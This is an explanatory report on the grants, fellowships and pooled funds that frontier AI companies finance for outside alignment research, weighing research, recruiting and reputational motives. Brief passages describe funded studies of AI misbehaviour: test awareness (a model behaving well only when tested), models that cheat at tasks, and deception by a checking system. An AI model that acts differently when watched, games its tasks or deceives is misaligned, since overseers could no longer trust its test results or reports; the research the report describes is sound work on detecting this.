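# Grants and fellowships that frontier AI companies fund for outside alignment research

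## What AI companies pay for outside their own staff

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models and employ researchers to keep those models safe. Several of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also fund outside alignment research by professors, doctoral students, nonprofit laboratories and engineers who want to change fields. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human oversight. The companies support this outside work through grants, fellowships, free computing power, and funds they share with governments and charities. The oldest of the six main programmes dates from October 2023, and four opened in 2025 or 2026.

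The companies' motives for funding outside alignment research are open to dispute. They might want to obtain the research, recruit the researchers, or improve their reputation, and a single programme can do all three.

### The problem the money is for

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that runs the largest of the shared funds, describes alignment research in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as work on how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and remains under human control. One standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate a model's answers and then trains the model to give the kind of answer they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a call for research proposals, gives the example of a model that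 writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human could reliably judge whether such a program is safe to run, so human ratings would stop being a useful signal when mistakes matter most.

Some researchers study weak-to-strong generalisation by training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements and checking whether it learns what the supervisor meant or copies the supervisor's errors. Others work on scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people evaluate what other AI systems produce. Interpretability researchers examine the computations behind a model's answers, hoping to build something like a lie detector. Others build "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw, to learn how misbehaviour arises. Outside machine learning, a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is using a grant from the British fund to apply the economics of rules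 and incentives to the control of AI systems.

Alignment is only one part of AI safety, and the companies' programmes also fund other parts. Anthropic's fellows also work on computer security, and OpenAI's newer fellowship lists privacy and the misuse of models among its priorities. Money that a company announces for "safety" may therefore fund something other than alignment.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which accompanied a donation in February 2026, argues for dividing the work between AI companies and outside researchers. It says companies should do the work that needs the newest models and a great deal of computing, but often have no advantage in theoretical and exploratory research. Outside teams with different assumptions are also a hedge in case today's main methods stop working on stronger systems. When Anthropic launched its fellowship, it said that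 many able engineers and researchers were interested in safety but unsure how to move into it, and that the field needed more people. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says that millions of AI agents built by different organisations will soon interact, and that a company testing only its own models in isolation will miss problems that arise between them.

### Four forms of support

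OpenAI's Superalignment grants, named after its project on controlling AI much smarter than people, offered university laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers between $100,000 and $2 million for projects they would run themselves. Applicants didn't need previous experience in alignment. OpenAI announced the $10 million programme jointly with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* said Schmidt contributed at least half the money, but provided no documents to support this. OpenAI accepted applications until 18 February 2024 and selected the grantees itself. According to the answers it posted for applicants, grantees had to send a brief email every quarter and make their results public at the end. They could talk to OpenAI's researchers in a shared chat workspace and at planned office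 hours.

The same programme included a one-year, $150,000 award for graduate students, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI called it a fellowship, though in practice it resembled a grant. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to the students so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it.

A fellowship usually supports one person for a fixed time and provides a mentor and a research budget. The Anthropic Fellows Program began in March 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. More than 200 fellows have since taken part, according to Anthropic's call for the January 2027 cohort, and a term now lasts four months. For the cohorts that started in mid-2026, Anthropic offered fellows in the United States $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for the computing power needed to run and train models. Over four months, that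 is roughly $67,000 for the fellow and $60,000 for computing. Anthropic selects fellows through reference checks, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. Constellation, an organisation that runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, manages the process as Anthropic's "official recruiting partner".

Fellows are not Anthropic employees, but they work 40 hours a week on a project in line with Anthropic's research priorities. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas, and the fellows choose among them and help shape the work, aiming for a public result such as a paper. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar program, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, on 6 April. Its first term runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get OpenAI mentors, a monthly stipend and desks at the same Constellation workspace, and each must produce a substantial paper, dataset or benchmark (a standard test for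 comparing models).

Company researchers also mentor people in fellowships that no company runs, so the companies contribute staff time, whoever pays the stipend. The best known of these fellowships is MATS, a 12-week research programme. @joy (2026) notes in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that MATS often leads to jobs at the companies.

A pooled fund has several donors and is run by a body that is either separate from the companies or shared by them. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, for example, dates from October 2023 and holds a little over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, administered it at first. The Forum, an industry body that the same four companies helped to found, took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close.

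The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, keeps its donors further from grant decisions. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and government agencies from Britain, Canada and Australia. The first round drew more than 800 applications. Institute staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board, who selected 60. OpenAI's £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total, paid for more projects from a pool that reviewers had already vetted, and OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection.

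Google DeepMind has a direct role in choosing projects for the multi-agent safety fund that it opened in June 2026 with Schmidt Sciences (Eric Schmidt's research charity), the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British research agency ARIA and Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders consider proposals jointly, Schmidt Sciences manages the process, and whichever funder backs a project may attach its own conditions. Proposals are judged partly on why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem anyway. Schmidt Sciences normally pays for its projects one year at a time, and continued funding depends on annual scientific and financial reports. The awardee usually keeps the intellectual property.

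Support can also come as credits instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models, to people who study the safety of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The company chooses the recipients, and the main restriction on them is that they can spend the credits only on Tinker. The credits may also cost the company less than their face value if its machines would otherwise be idle, so $50,000 in credits is not equivalent to $50,000 in cash.

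Model access is harder to price. It ranges from the public interface to the internal workings of an unreleased model, and the well-known programmes offer access near the public end. OpenAI's fellows receive credits for its commercial interface but no access to internal systems. Anthropic has told applicants that fellows will mainly use open-source models and public interfaces. A fellow may therefore talk every week to someone who works on the company's strongest model but run experiments on roughly what the public can use. This limits the research fellows can do, because studying some questions about how a frontier model acquires its behaviour requires training data and intermediate versions that the company keeps private.

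Much of what technology companies give to universities is not for alignment research. *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows* (Yeh, 2026) announced $13 million from Google.org for a programme with 148 new doctoral fellows in 38 countries. The students also get compute and Google mentors (Rojas, 2026, *Google backs 148 PhD fellows with $13 million for AI research*), so the package resembles an alignment fellowship. But the programme covers 11 areas of computer science, and only the part that pays for alignment work would belong in a comparison with the programmes below.

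| Programme | Start | Announced sum or stipend | Form | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | Over $10 million | Pooled fund | Meridian Institute administered it; Frontier Model Forum has since mid-2025 |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | Applications closed February 2024 | $10 million, in grants of $100,000 to $2 million | Grants | OpenAI |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | March 2025 | $3,850 a week plus about $15,000 a month for compute (2026 terms) | Fellowship | Anthropic, through Constellation |
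| The Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million, in grants of up to about £1 million | Pooled fund | UK AI Security Institute and expert reviewers |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Announced April 2026, first term September 2026 | Monthly stipend plus compute | Fellowship | OpenAI |
| Multi-agent safety fund | June 2026 | Up to $10 million, in awards of up to $1 million | Pooled fund | The funders jointly, Google DeepMind among them |

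The sums in the table are hard to compare because the pooled totals include money from governments and charities, and the fellowships have no announced total. If each of Anthropic's 200 fellows had received the 2026 terms for four months, the programme would have cost about $25 million, two and a half times the headline figure for the Superalignment grants. Early cohorts had different terms, so this estimate could be some way off, but the programme is plainly not small.

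### Three explanations and what would count for each

Suppose first that the companies mainly want the research. They have an unsolved problem, outsiders can do some of the work better or more cheaply, and everyone would benefit from a solution. Such a company would have good reason to let independent experts choose the projects, since they know fields that its own staff do not. It would pay for research on topics outside its own plans and leave researchers free to publish findings that embarrass it. Somebody would track and report the results, including failures. The money would also fund research that nobody would otherwise have done (additionality).

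If a company's main motive were recruiting, its funding would look different. Several months of joint work are a much better test of research ability than interviews, so a company short of safety researchers might gladly pay for the trial. It would choose people more than projects. Its own staff would lead the work, on questions the company already cares about, and many job offers would follow. The key measure is the conversion rate, the share of fellows who later take a full-time job at the company that funded them. Anthropic puts its own at over 35%. A company that mainly wanted to hire would also have little reason to give to a pooled fund, because it would meet the researchers late or never.

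If AI companies funded outside alignment research mainly for their reputation, the announcement would matter more to them than the research. Companies that warn of grave risks from their own products benefit from evidence that they take those risks seriously. They would probably launch programs close to bad press, staff departures or a vote on regulation, and put large round sums and respected partners in the headline. Afterwards they would publish no full list of recipients and no account of what the recipients found, and they might not fund a second round. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* interprets the 2026 fellowship partly in this way, setting it beside a critical investigation in the *New Yorker* and OpenAI's decision that February to disband an internal safety team.

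Several of these signs are weaker than they look. A high publication rate fits every explanation, because a published paper is a research result, a work sample for a hiring manager and good material for a press office. Job offers would follow even from a programme that wasn't designed for hiring, because the companies are large employers in a small field and newly trained people need work. OpenAI and its rivals attract criticism so often that almost any launch date falls near some of it, so a pattern across many launches would be stronger evidence than one coincidence. Silence after a launch is also consistent with a good fund, since a small team may never write the follow-up.

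Motives can also differ within one company. The researcher who designs a fellowship may want a question answered, while the manager who approves the budget wants to hire and the press office picks the date. It is therefore more useful to ask which purpose shaped a given decision, such as who selects recipients, who leads the work, what gets published or when the funding ends, than to look for a single company-wide motive. The hardest thing to establish will be additionality, meaning whether the funding led to research that would not have happened otherwise, because a strong applicant who loses one grant often finds another, and nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the money.

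## The case that the programmes support research the companies cannot do themselves

OpenAI set out the fullest version of this case in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI made claims about both cost and risk, and someone can accept the claim about risk while doubting the one about cost.

### OpenAI's argument

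OpenAI bases the division of labour described earlier on comparative advantage. A group has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do to perform it. Even if OpenAI's researchers were better than a university group at proving theorems about how models learn, OpenAI could still gain by leaving the theorems to the university, because its staff would have more time for experiments that nobody outside the company can run.

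One argument for funding outside research is that it reduces the risk of relying on a company's own assumptions. OpenAI says that progress towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people can, may depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem itself. A company would then need research that does not share its assumptions, which OpenAI calls "uncorrelated" work.

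Suppose a company pursues five methods, each with a 20% chance of working on superhuman systems. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If they all depend on one assumption and so succeed or fail together, the chance is only 20%. A sixth method that depends on that assumption adds nothing, but an independent method with a 10% chance raises the total to 28%. A company could therefore sensibly pay for research that its own staff expect to fail.

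OpenAI concludes that it should support outside teams, including teams whose ideas don't fit any one company's plans. If OpenAI's staff picked the projects, they would probably favour proposals that share their assumptions, and the grants would be a weaker hedge against those assumptions being wrong. So the argument supports pooled funds with separate reviewers much more strongly than it supports fellowships in which company mentors pitch the projects.

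### Is the companies' own research too uniform?

Some support for the claim about risk comes from people who ran the British fund. Members of the Institute's alignment team have since co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to combine alignment theory with experiments. They write that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. They also say that a researcher who joins a company to try something different tends to end up doing urgent work on nearer-term systems. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution's research, has first-hand knowledge of such companies from working at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. But he and his colleagues were launching an alternative that needed money and staff, and they gave no count of projects to support their claim.

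Their plans show more concretely what the companies may be neglecting. Resolution describes most company methods as reactive, meaning that they work but nobody can say in advance if or when they will fail. It wants reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well on long tasks in the outside world. One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, which underlie every frontier model. Resolution hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then move real training closer to those assumptions. This work might take years to affect a product, if it ever did, and a company with a model to release has more urgent work for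 its staff.

The claim about cost is more doubtful, because theory is becoming expensive. Mathematicians once needed little more than time and colleagues. Resolution now expects AI models to do a large part of its research, and cites the recent refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, as evidence that frontier models can make progress in mathematics. It initially sought to raise $100 million to $150 million, and expects to spend heavily on tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for using their models. It also expects some of the best models to stay unavailable to the public for long periods.

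If theorists with the best models make the fastest progress, companies will gain an advantage in theory too, and outside theorists will need the companies to provide model access as well as money. That would weaken OpenAI's reason for leaving theory to universities. The reason to diversify would remain, since a company with better tools for proving theorems can still apply them to the same few ideas.

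### How The Alignment Project selects its grants

When the UK AI Security Institute opened the fund with £15 million, it asked for research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they attempt them, and on how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. According to the Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants began with a short form with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. The Institute judged these forms on relevance, feasibility, novelty, the team's ability to deliver, and "actionability", which covers whether the project has tangible outputs that somebody could use.

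The UK AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that the staff member who spent three or four weeks helping them improve their plan would not sit on the panel that assessed the finished proposal, so that nobody would judge a project they had helped write. Non-profit applicants could receive grants, typically of £50,000 to £1 million, while for-profit companies could receive investment in exchange for shares. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed compute, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

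The UK AI Security Institute reported that the 800-odd applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. About one in thirteen succeeded. The 60 winning projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If they shared the whole £27 million, they received about £450,000 each on average, and OpenAI's £5.6 million would have covered roughly twelve of them.

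OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection, and the dates support this. The Institute had planned to tell applicants its decisions in November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced its contribution.

The fund's rules are looser than OpenAI's account of its gift might suggest. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that each funder in the coalition could review and score proposals by its own criteria. Anthropic backed the fund from the start, so it could have scored proposals.

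Two of the seven expert advisers who guide the fund's research focus also have ties to frontier companies. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and the UK AI Security Institute lists Sydney Levine as a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind. Two advisers cannot dictate the agenda, and the field is so small that a panel with no company ties would exclude many of the people who know it best. Still, the companies are more closely connected to the fund than a reader of OpenAI's announcement would guess.

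The companies may also benefit from the results. Grantees own what they develop, but the UK AI Security Institute requires them to give the fund a free worldwide licence, which the fund can pass on to others. A company that mainly wanted the research would have good reason to support a fund on these terms.

### What the grants pay for

Scientist AI probably departs furthest from the companies' plans. It is a project of LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Frontier companies are building agents, which pursue goals over many steps, while LawZero wants to build a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less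 likely to deceive. The system also tracks the source and reliability of its information. Such a system might still be useful if agents cannot be made safe, so it is a good example of the hedge OpenAI describes. Bengio also advises the fund, and the Institute had promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a more basic problem, which is how to predict the outcome of training. Today's optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, produce strong models. But many different solutions can fit the same training data, and researchers can't easily predict which one an optimiser will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli will test a method called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might be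 able to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complicated, aligned ones. The economists Bergemann and Morris will study memory. Designers can decide what an AI system remembers and forgets, which may let them shape its behaviour in ways that aren't possible with people.

Other grants are closer to what the companies already need. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, announced a two-year grant that pays five researchers to study test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only during tests, the test results are misleading. The team plans to release benchmarks, methods for detecting test awareness inside a model, and techniques for reducing it. Every frontier company relies on safety tests, so each has its own reasons to work on this. The grant may well be worthwhile, since outsiders can publish tools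 that all the companies can use, but it is a weak example of research uncorrelated with the companies' own.

The Canadian grants are smaller. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, reported that two of its researchers would each receive $165,000 for a year, with an option for a second year. Bei Jiang will use statistical methods from the study of rare events to estimate failures that ordinary testing almost never catches. Linglong Kong will test whether a statistical form of continued training can correct a model that has begun to cheat at its tasks. Both grants came through a Canadian member of the coalition, while the Tübingen grant came from the British government. The fund is therefore partly a shared selection process in which several donors pay through their own channels.

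Some of these examples fit OpenAI's argument better than others, and together they are a poor sample of the portfolio. The Institute chose the LawZero, Stanford and economics projects to show the range of what it funds, so they are probably more unusual than the typical grant.

The fund's terms may also discourage the speculative work that OpenAI says it wants. The Institute told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between quick and distant benefits. But it also required every proposal to meet its standards for feasibility and actionability, recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, and normally paid monthly in arrears as teams reported on milestones. A theorist who expects five years of failed attempts would struggle to write that application. Public funders have good reasons for such rules, since they must account for the money, but a company that wanted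 a stronger hedge could also offer funding that allows more time for results.

### Google's money for universities

The argument for Google DeepMind's multi-agent fund is instead that no company is responsible for the result when agents from many companies interact. By contrast, when one company's agent fails, its customers complain and the company has a reason to fix it. Interacting agents might collude or, in an example from Google DeepMind, set off a sudden flurry of economic activity. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the Cooperative AI Foundation expects markets to solve some of these problems but not others. Everyone would benefit from the research, but nobody can charge for it, which is a standard economic case for charity or public money.

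The five partners offer up to $300,000 for exploratory studies and between $300,000 and $1 million for larger projects, which can last one or two years. The $10 million total would fund ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000. Researchers could propose simulated marketplaces for testing agents, studies of how groups of agents acquire abilities or become unstable, tests of the systems agents use to identify themselves and make commitments, and ways to monitor agents at scale. Universities and nonprofits must lead the projects, though companies may join as partners. Applications closed in August 2026, and the partners promised decisions that autumn. They do not appear to have named any recipients by early December, so it is too early to judge the selection.

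The fund is less clearly a hedge than The Alignment Project. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, three papers inspired the call, one each from Google DeepMind, the British agency ARIA and the foundation itself. Google DeepMind's paper is about the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from networks of specialised systems instead of a single powerful model. Applicants will therefore work on an agenda that a frontier company helped to write. That suits a company that has identified a problem and wants help with it, but the agenda is less independent than the frameworks OpenAI says the field needs.

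Most of Google's other academic funding has little to do with alignment. The Google Academic Research Awards support university researchers in fields including education, climate science and quantum physics. None of the categories in Google Research's *Google Academic Research Award Program recipients* is for alignment. The closest is "AI for privacy, safety, & security", which has 20 projects. Judging by their titles, about four concern the security of AI agents, such as a Cornell project on protecting agents from manipulation. Most of the rest address older problems such as scams, malware and software flaws, often using AI as a tool. Work on agent security overlaps with alignment, but protecting an agent from attackers does not ensure that it pursues the right goal.

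Google.org awarded $36 million to 17 organisations that use AI on climate and health problems (Johnson, 2026, *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*). Together with the $13 million doctoral programme described earlier, that comes to $49 million. The multi-agent fund is worth at most $10 million, and Google and Google DeepMind share the cost with three other organisations. Supporting climate science is legitimate and shouldn't be counted as a failure to support alignment, but a total for Google's "academic AI funding" would be almost no guide to how much alignment research it pays for.

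### Would a company that believed this give more?

The sums are tiny by the companies' standards. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn called the £27 million a rounding error beside the trillions going into AI development, and noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's gift was less than a thousandth of one per cent of that figure. The comparison is a little unfair, because a valuation is an estimate of a company's worth, not money it can spend. A comparison with what other funders pay for similar research would be more useful.

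In 2024 Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects, by Transformer's count. OpenAI's $7.5 million gift was substantial by comparison. But the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since committed $160 million to Resolution, which described the grant in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of that sum, $108 million is a base grant and the rest depends on hiring and compute needs. Resolution is pursuing the kind of theoretical, diversified programme that OpenAI argues for, with a grant 21 times the size of OpenAI's gift.

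Resolution itself says that a shortage of experienced researchers to found new teams makes it hard to spend more, so a company could reasonably argue that the field does not lack money. But The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals. At the average grant size, the other 41 would have cost about £18 million. Reviewers presumably rejected some of them on merit, so funding just the good ones would have cost less, and any of the large companies in the coalition could have paid for them.

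Free-riding is another, less flattering explanation for a small gift, though it doesn't require insincerity. Published alignment research helps a company's rivals as much as the company that paid for it, so even a firm that fully accepted OpenAI's argument would be tempted to give a little and hope that others gave the rest. A small gift therefore doesn't prove that a company disbelieves its own case. It does count against OpenAI's stated reason for giving, which is its mission to make artificial general intelligence safe and beneficial for everyone, because a company acting on that mission would count the benefit to its rivals as a gain. The most natural reading is that OpenAI values outside research, but much less than its language implies.

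The short duration of the grants is weaker evidence. Research meant as a hedge against the failure of today's methods has to continue until that failure becomes apparent, but the British fund told applicants that it would not cover a full four-year doctorate, and the multi-agent fund limits its grants to two years. A funder who expects superintelligence within a few years could reasonably reply that longer projects would finish too late. But that is a reason to spend more now, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* website says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, despite the government's promise of a second round that summer.

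## The case that the fellowships are a way of hiring

While a second round of The Alignment Project looks doubtful, the Anthropic Fellows Program has grown quickly. The pilot had 10 to 15 places, the October 2025 cohort had 32 according to Blockchain.News, and more than 200 people have now taken part. Companies rarely expand a programme this much in eighteen months without getting something in return, and the most obvious return here is new staff.

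At launch, Anthropic offered each fellow $2,100 a week for six months and a research budget of about $10,000 a month. Weekly pay has since risen 83%, to $3,850, and the monthly compute budget has also grown, but the term is now four months. The total cost per fellow has therefore risen only slightly, from roughly $115,000 to $125,000. The stipend is now equivalent to about $200,000 a year, enough that an experienced software engineer might leave a job to try research.

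### Why a company would want a four-month trial

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the MATS fellowship, described the hiring problem in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year, and he believed one person there had 18 direct reports. Each new hire on a team like that takes up some of a manager's scarce attention, so managers want people who can soon lead research themselves. Kidd said hiring managers tell him they have the money and the need but can't find enough people who meet their standard.

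According to Kidd, candidates get hired on a finished piece of research, good technical skills and a reference from someone the field trusts. A fellow can leave with all three, and the person best placed to give the reference already works at Anthropic. Kidd runs a training programme, so he stands to benefit if people believe that companies can't find trained people. Still, a team trying to triple in size every year would clearly find it useful to try candidates out for a long period before hiring them.

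### From application to job offer

Applicants must program fluently in Python and be able to work full-time in the United States, Britain or Canada. They don't need a doctorate, a published paper or experience in machine learning, and Anthropic says that physicists and mathematicians have done well. Kidd recalled that about 2% of applicants were accepted, compared with roughly 7% of those who completed the full MATS application.

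Anthropic tests and interviews applicants, then matches the successful ones with mentors and projects. It may extend the four-month term, and some fellows receive a job offer. Anthropic does not guarantee anyone a job, but it tells applicants that strong performance may indicate a good fit.

Anthropic's selection criteria have moved towards hiring. In 2024 it looked for people who were excited about doing safety research full-time, including after the fellowship. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, it looked for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". A programme meant to supply the whole field would not need that preference. Anthropic was considering hiring from the start, though, since it mentioned in the 2024 announcement that several employees had begun as outside collaborators.

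Constellation's title of "official recruiting partner" is weaker evidence than it sounds, since it may mean only that Constellation recruited fellows.

Some features of the programme are poorly suited to hiring. In an ordinary internship, Anthropic could watch candidates use its own tools and could keep their results private, whereas fellows mostly work with public models and aim to publish. Anthropic sponsors visas for employees but not for fellows, so the programme excludes many people the company could hire. MATS says about half of its fellows are international.

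### What the conversion figures count

Anthropic has published at least four figures on what happens to fellows after their fellowships. The figures count different events in different groups, though they look like updates of a single statistic.

| Where Anthropic published it | Figure | Group | Event counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the programme page | Over 40% | First cohort | Joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety |
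| Posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts | Over 40% | "Previous cohorts" | Received a full-time offer |
| Reinforcement learning posting, mid-2026 | 25–50% | "Previous cohorts" | Received a full-time offer |
| Programme page, autumn 2026 | Over 35% | Past cohorts | Joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety |

A fellow can turn down an offer, so not every offer leads to a hire. The first figure also comes from a small cohort. Anthropic had planned it at 10 to 15 people, so "over 40%" could mean as few as five, and one person's decision would have moved the rate by seven to ten percentage points. The 35% figure covers many more people. If all 200 fellows belonged to past cohorts, at least 70 have joined Anthropic. The true number is probably lower, because the 200 may include fellows who haven't finished.

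The number of fellows Anthropic hired has almost certainly risen, from perhaps half a dozen to several dozen, even though the share hired fell from 40% to 35%. Both percentages are minimums, and the most recent fellows have had less time to move into a job, so the fall doesn't mean that Anthropic has become less interested in hiring fellows.

Anthropic doesn't explain the range of 25% to 50%, which presumably reflects differences between cohorts. It also doesn't say what kind of jobs it offered, so a fellow hired to make Claude better at chemistry would count as having received an offer, even though that job isn't safety work. OpenAI's newer fellowship has no conversion rate yet because its first term is still running.

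### What a hire costs

The stipend and compute for one fellow come to roughly $125,000. At a conversion rate of 35%, Anthropic supports almost three fellows for each one it hires:

$125,000 ÷ 0.35 ≈ $357,000

The fellowships cost about $360,000 per hire, or $313,000 if 40% of fellows were hired. Almost half of the money goes on compute, which an employee doing the same research would also have used. Counting only the stipend, the cost is about $190,000 per hire.

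The calculation leaves out benefits, desks and the work of reviewing applications. The largest omission is probably mentors' time. If a mentor who earned $1 million a year spent a tenth of their time on one fellow for four months, that would add about $33,000 per fellow, or $95,000 per hire. Some fellows would also have got a job at Anthropic without the programme. If that were true of half of those who joined, the cost of each additional hire would double to more than $700,000.

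Other omissions make the programme look more expensive than it is. Anthropic benefits from the research, including work by fellows it never hires. It also avoids some bad hires, which would take up senior staff's limited time.

Public figures on the cost of recruiting a frontier AI researcher are scarce. Tech Hiring Cost, an anonymous website, puts a specialist recruiter's fee for a mid-level machine-learning engineer at $52,800, or 24% of salary. It adds $25,000 for a signing bonus and $4,900 for interviewers' time, for a total of about $83,000. Those estimates are for an ordinary employer, and frontier companies pay much more. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* puts pay for most researchers at frontier companies at roughly $1 million a year. A 24% fee on that would be $240,000, though the actual fee would probably be lower, since much of the pay may be in shares.

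So the fellowship is an expensive way to find candidates, even on the most generous comparison. It looks like better value as a source of research. Kidd estimated that a junior software engineer joining a frontier company earns around $350,000 a year, or about $117,000 over four months. Anthropic pays a fellow a $67,000 stipend over the same period and can decide at the end whether to hire them. Recruiting may well be a main purpose of the programme, but the cost makes sense only if Anthropic also values the research or the long trial.

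### Fellows who work on Claude's capabilities

In mid-2026 Anthropic extended the fellowship to other teams, citing the success of the safety programme. It listed five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. The systems and reinforcement learning workstreams are the hardest to describe as support for outside alignment research.

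In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. An "environment" supplies the task and a way to score it, so a company that wants a model to improve at chemistry, for example, needs good chemistry environments. Anthropic's list of possible projects included environments that would improve Claude "at capabilities that are within your domain of expertise". Fellows might also improve training data or develop new learning algorithms. Two other items were closer to alignment: environments for safety-related tasks, and a study of how models generalise from their training.

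Anthropic described some of this work as "capabilities-focused". Constellation supported the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic supported the capabilities fellows directly and planned to separate the two sets of applications.

The current round still includes capabilities work. WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, a job-board copy of the posting for January 2027, lists the same reinforcement learning projects, including the environments for improving Claude. Systems fellows may simulate how AI chips handle their workloads, build pipelines that produce synthetic training data, or build infrastructure for other fellows' projects, some of which could concern safety. USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, advertised both workstreams to its students in September.

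Anthropic now advertises these two workstreams separately from the safety fellowship, in a posting that doesn't mention Constellation. It has also changed the programme's stated purpose. For the mid-2026 safety cohorts, the purpose was "to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". In the new posting, it is "to foster AI research and engineering talent".

The argument that outsiders can do research that companies neglect is weak here, because Anthropic sells access to Claude and so already has a strong commercial reason to make it more capable. It would be reasonable to count these fellowships as recruitment and product development and leave them out of any total for outside alignment research. But Anthropic doesn't publish the number of fellows in each workstream, so nobody outside the company can work out how much to subtract. Pay also varies. In its economics and policy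 posting for January 2027, Anthropic offers $4,615 a week, a fifth more than the $3,850 for systems and reinforcement learning.

The safety fellows' workstream still has its own programme page, with research areas such as scalable oversight, interpretability and model organisms, so none of this means that they have moved to capabilities work. The extension is mainly evidence that Anthropic found a mentored four-month project worked well enough to copy in teams that don't claim to help the outside alignment field.

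The separate Anthropic STEM Fellows Program brings in scientists and engineers for a few months to evaluate and improve Claude in their fields, using Anthropic's frontier models and internal tooling. Anthropic's safety fellows mostly lack this access. Anthropic may have good reasons for the difference, since safety fellows are supposed to publish, and confidential tools would make that harder. But the restriction appears to be a choice about what kind of programme to run, because the STEM fellows are temporary too.

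### How the outcomes compare with MATS

MATS is a useful comparison because it trains similar people but doesn't hire them for a company of its own. It is an independent charity whose mentors for the winter of 2027 come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research, among others. It offers those fellows $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. Fellows in technical subjects can also use up to $16,000 of compute a month, about as much as Anthropic provides. Anthropic's stipend is about $16,700 a month, more than two and a half times the MATS stipend, though MATS's free housing in Berkeley or London narrows the gap considerably.

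According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021, and 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. That 75% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 35%, because the MATS figure covers every employer in the field as well as independent researchers, while Anthropic's covers one company. MATS names the organisations that have hired its alumni but doesn't give numbers for each. Anthropic says it has supported "many more" fellows to work on safety elsewhere, but doesn't give a number either. If as many went elsewhere as joined Anthropic, about 70% of its fellows would have stayed in safety, much like MATS alumni, but that assumption is a guess.

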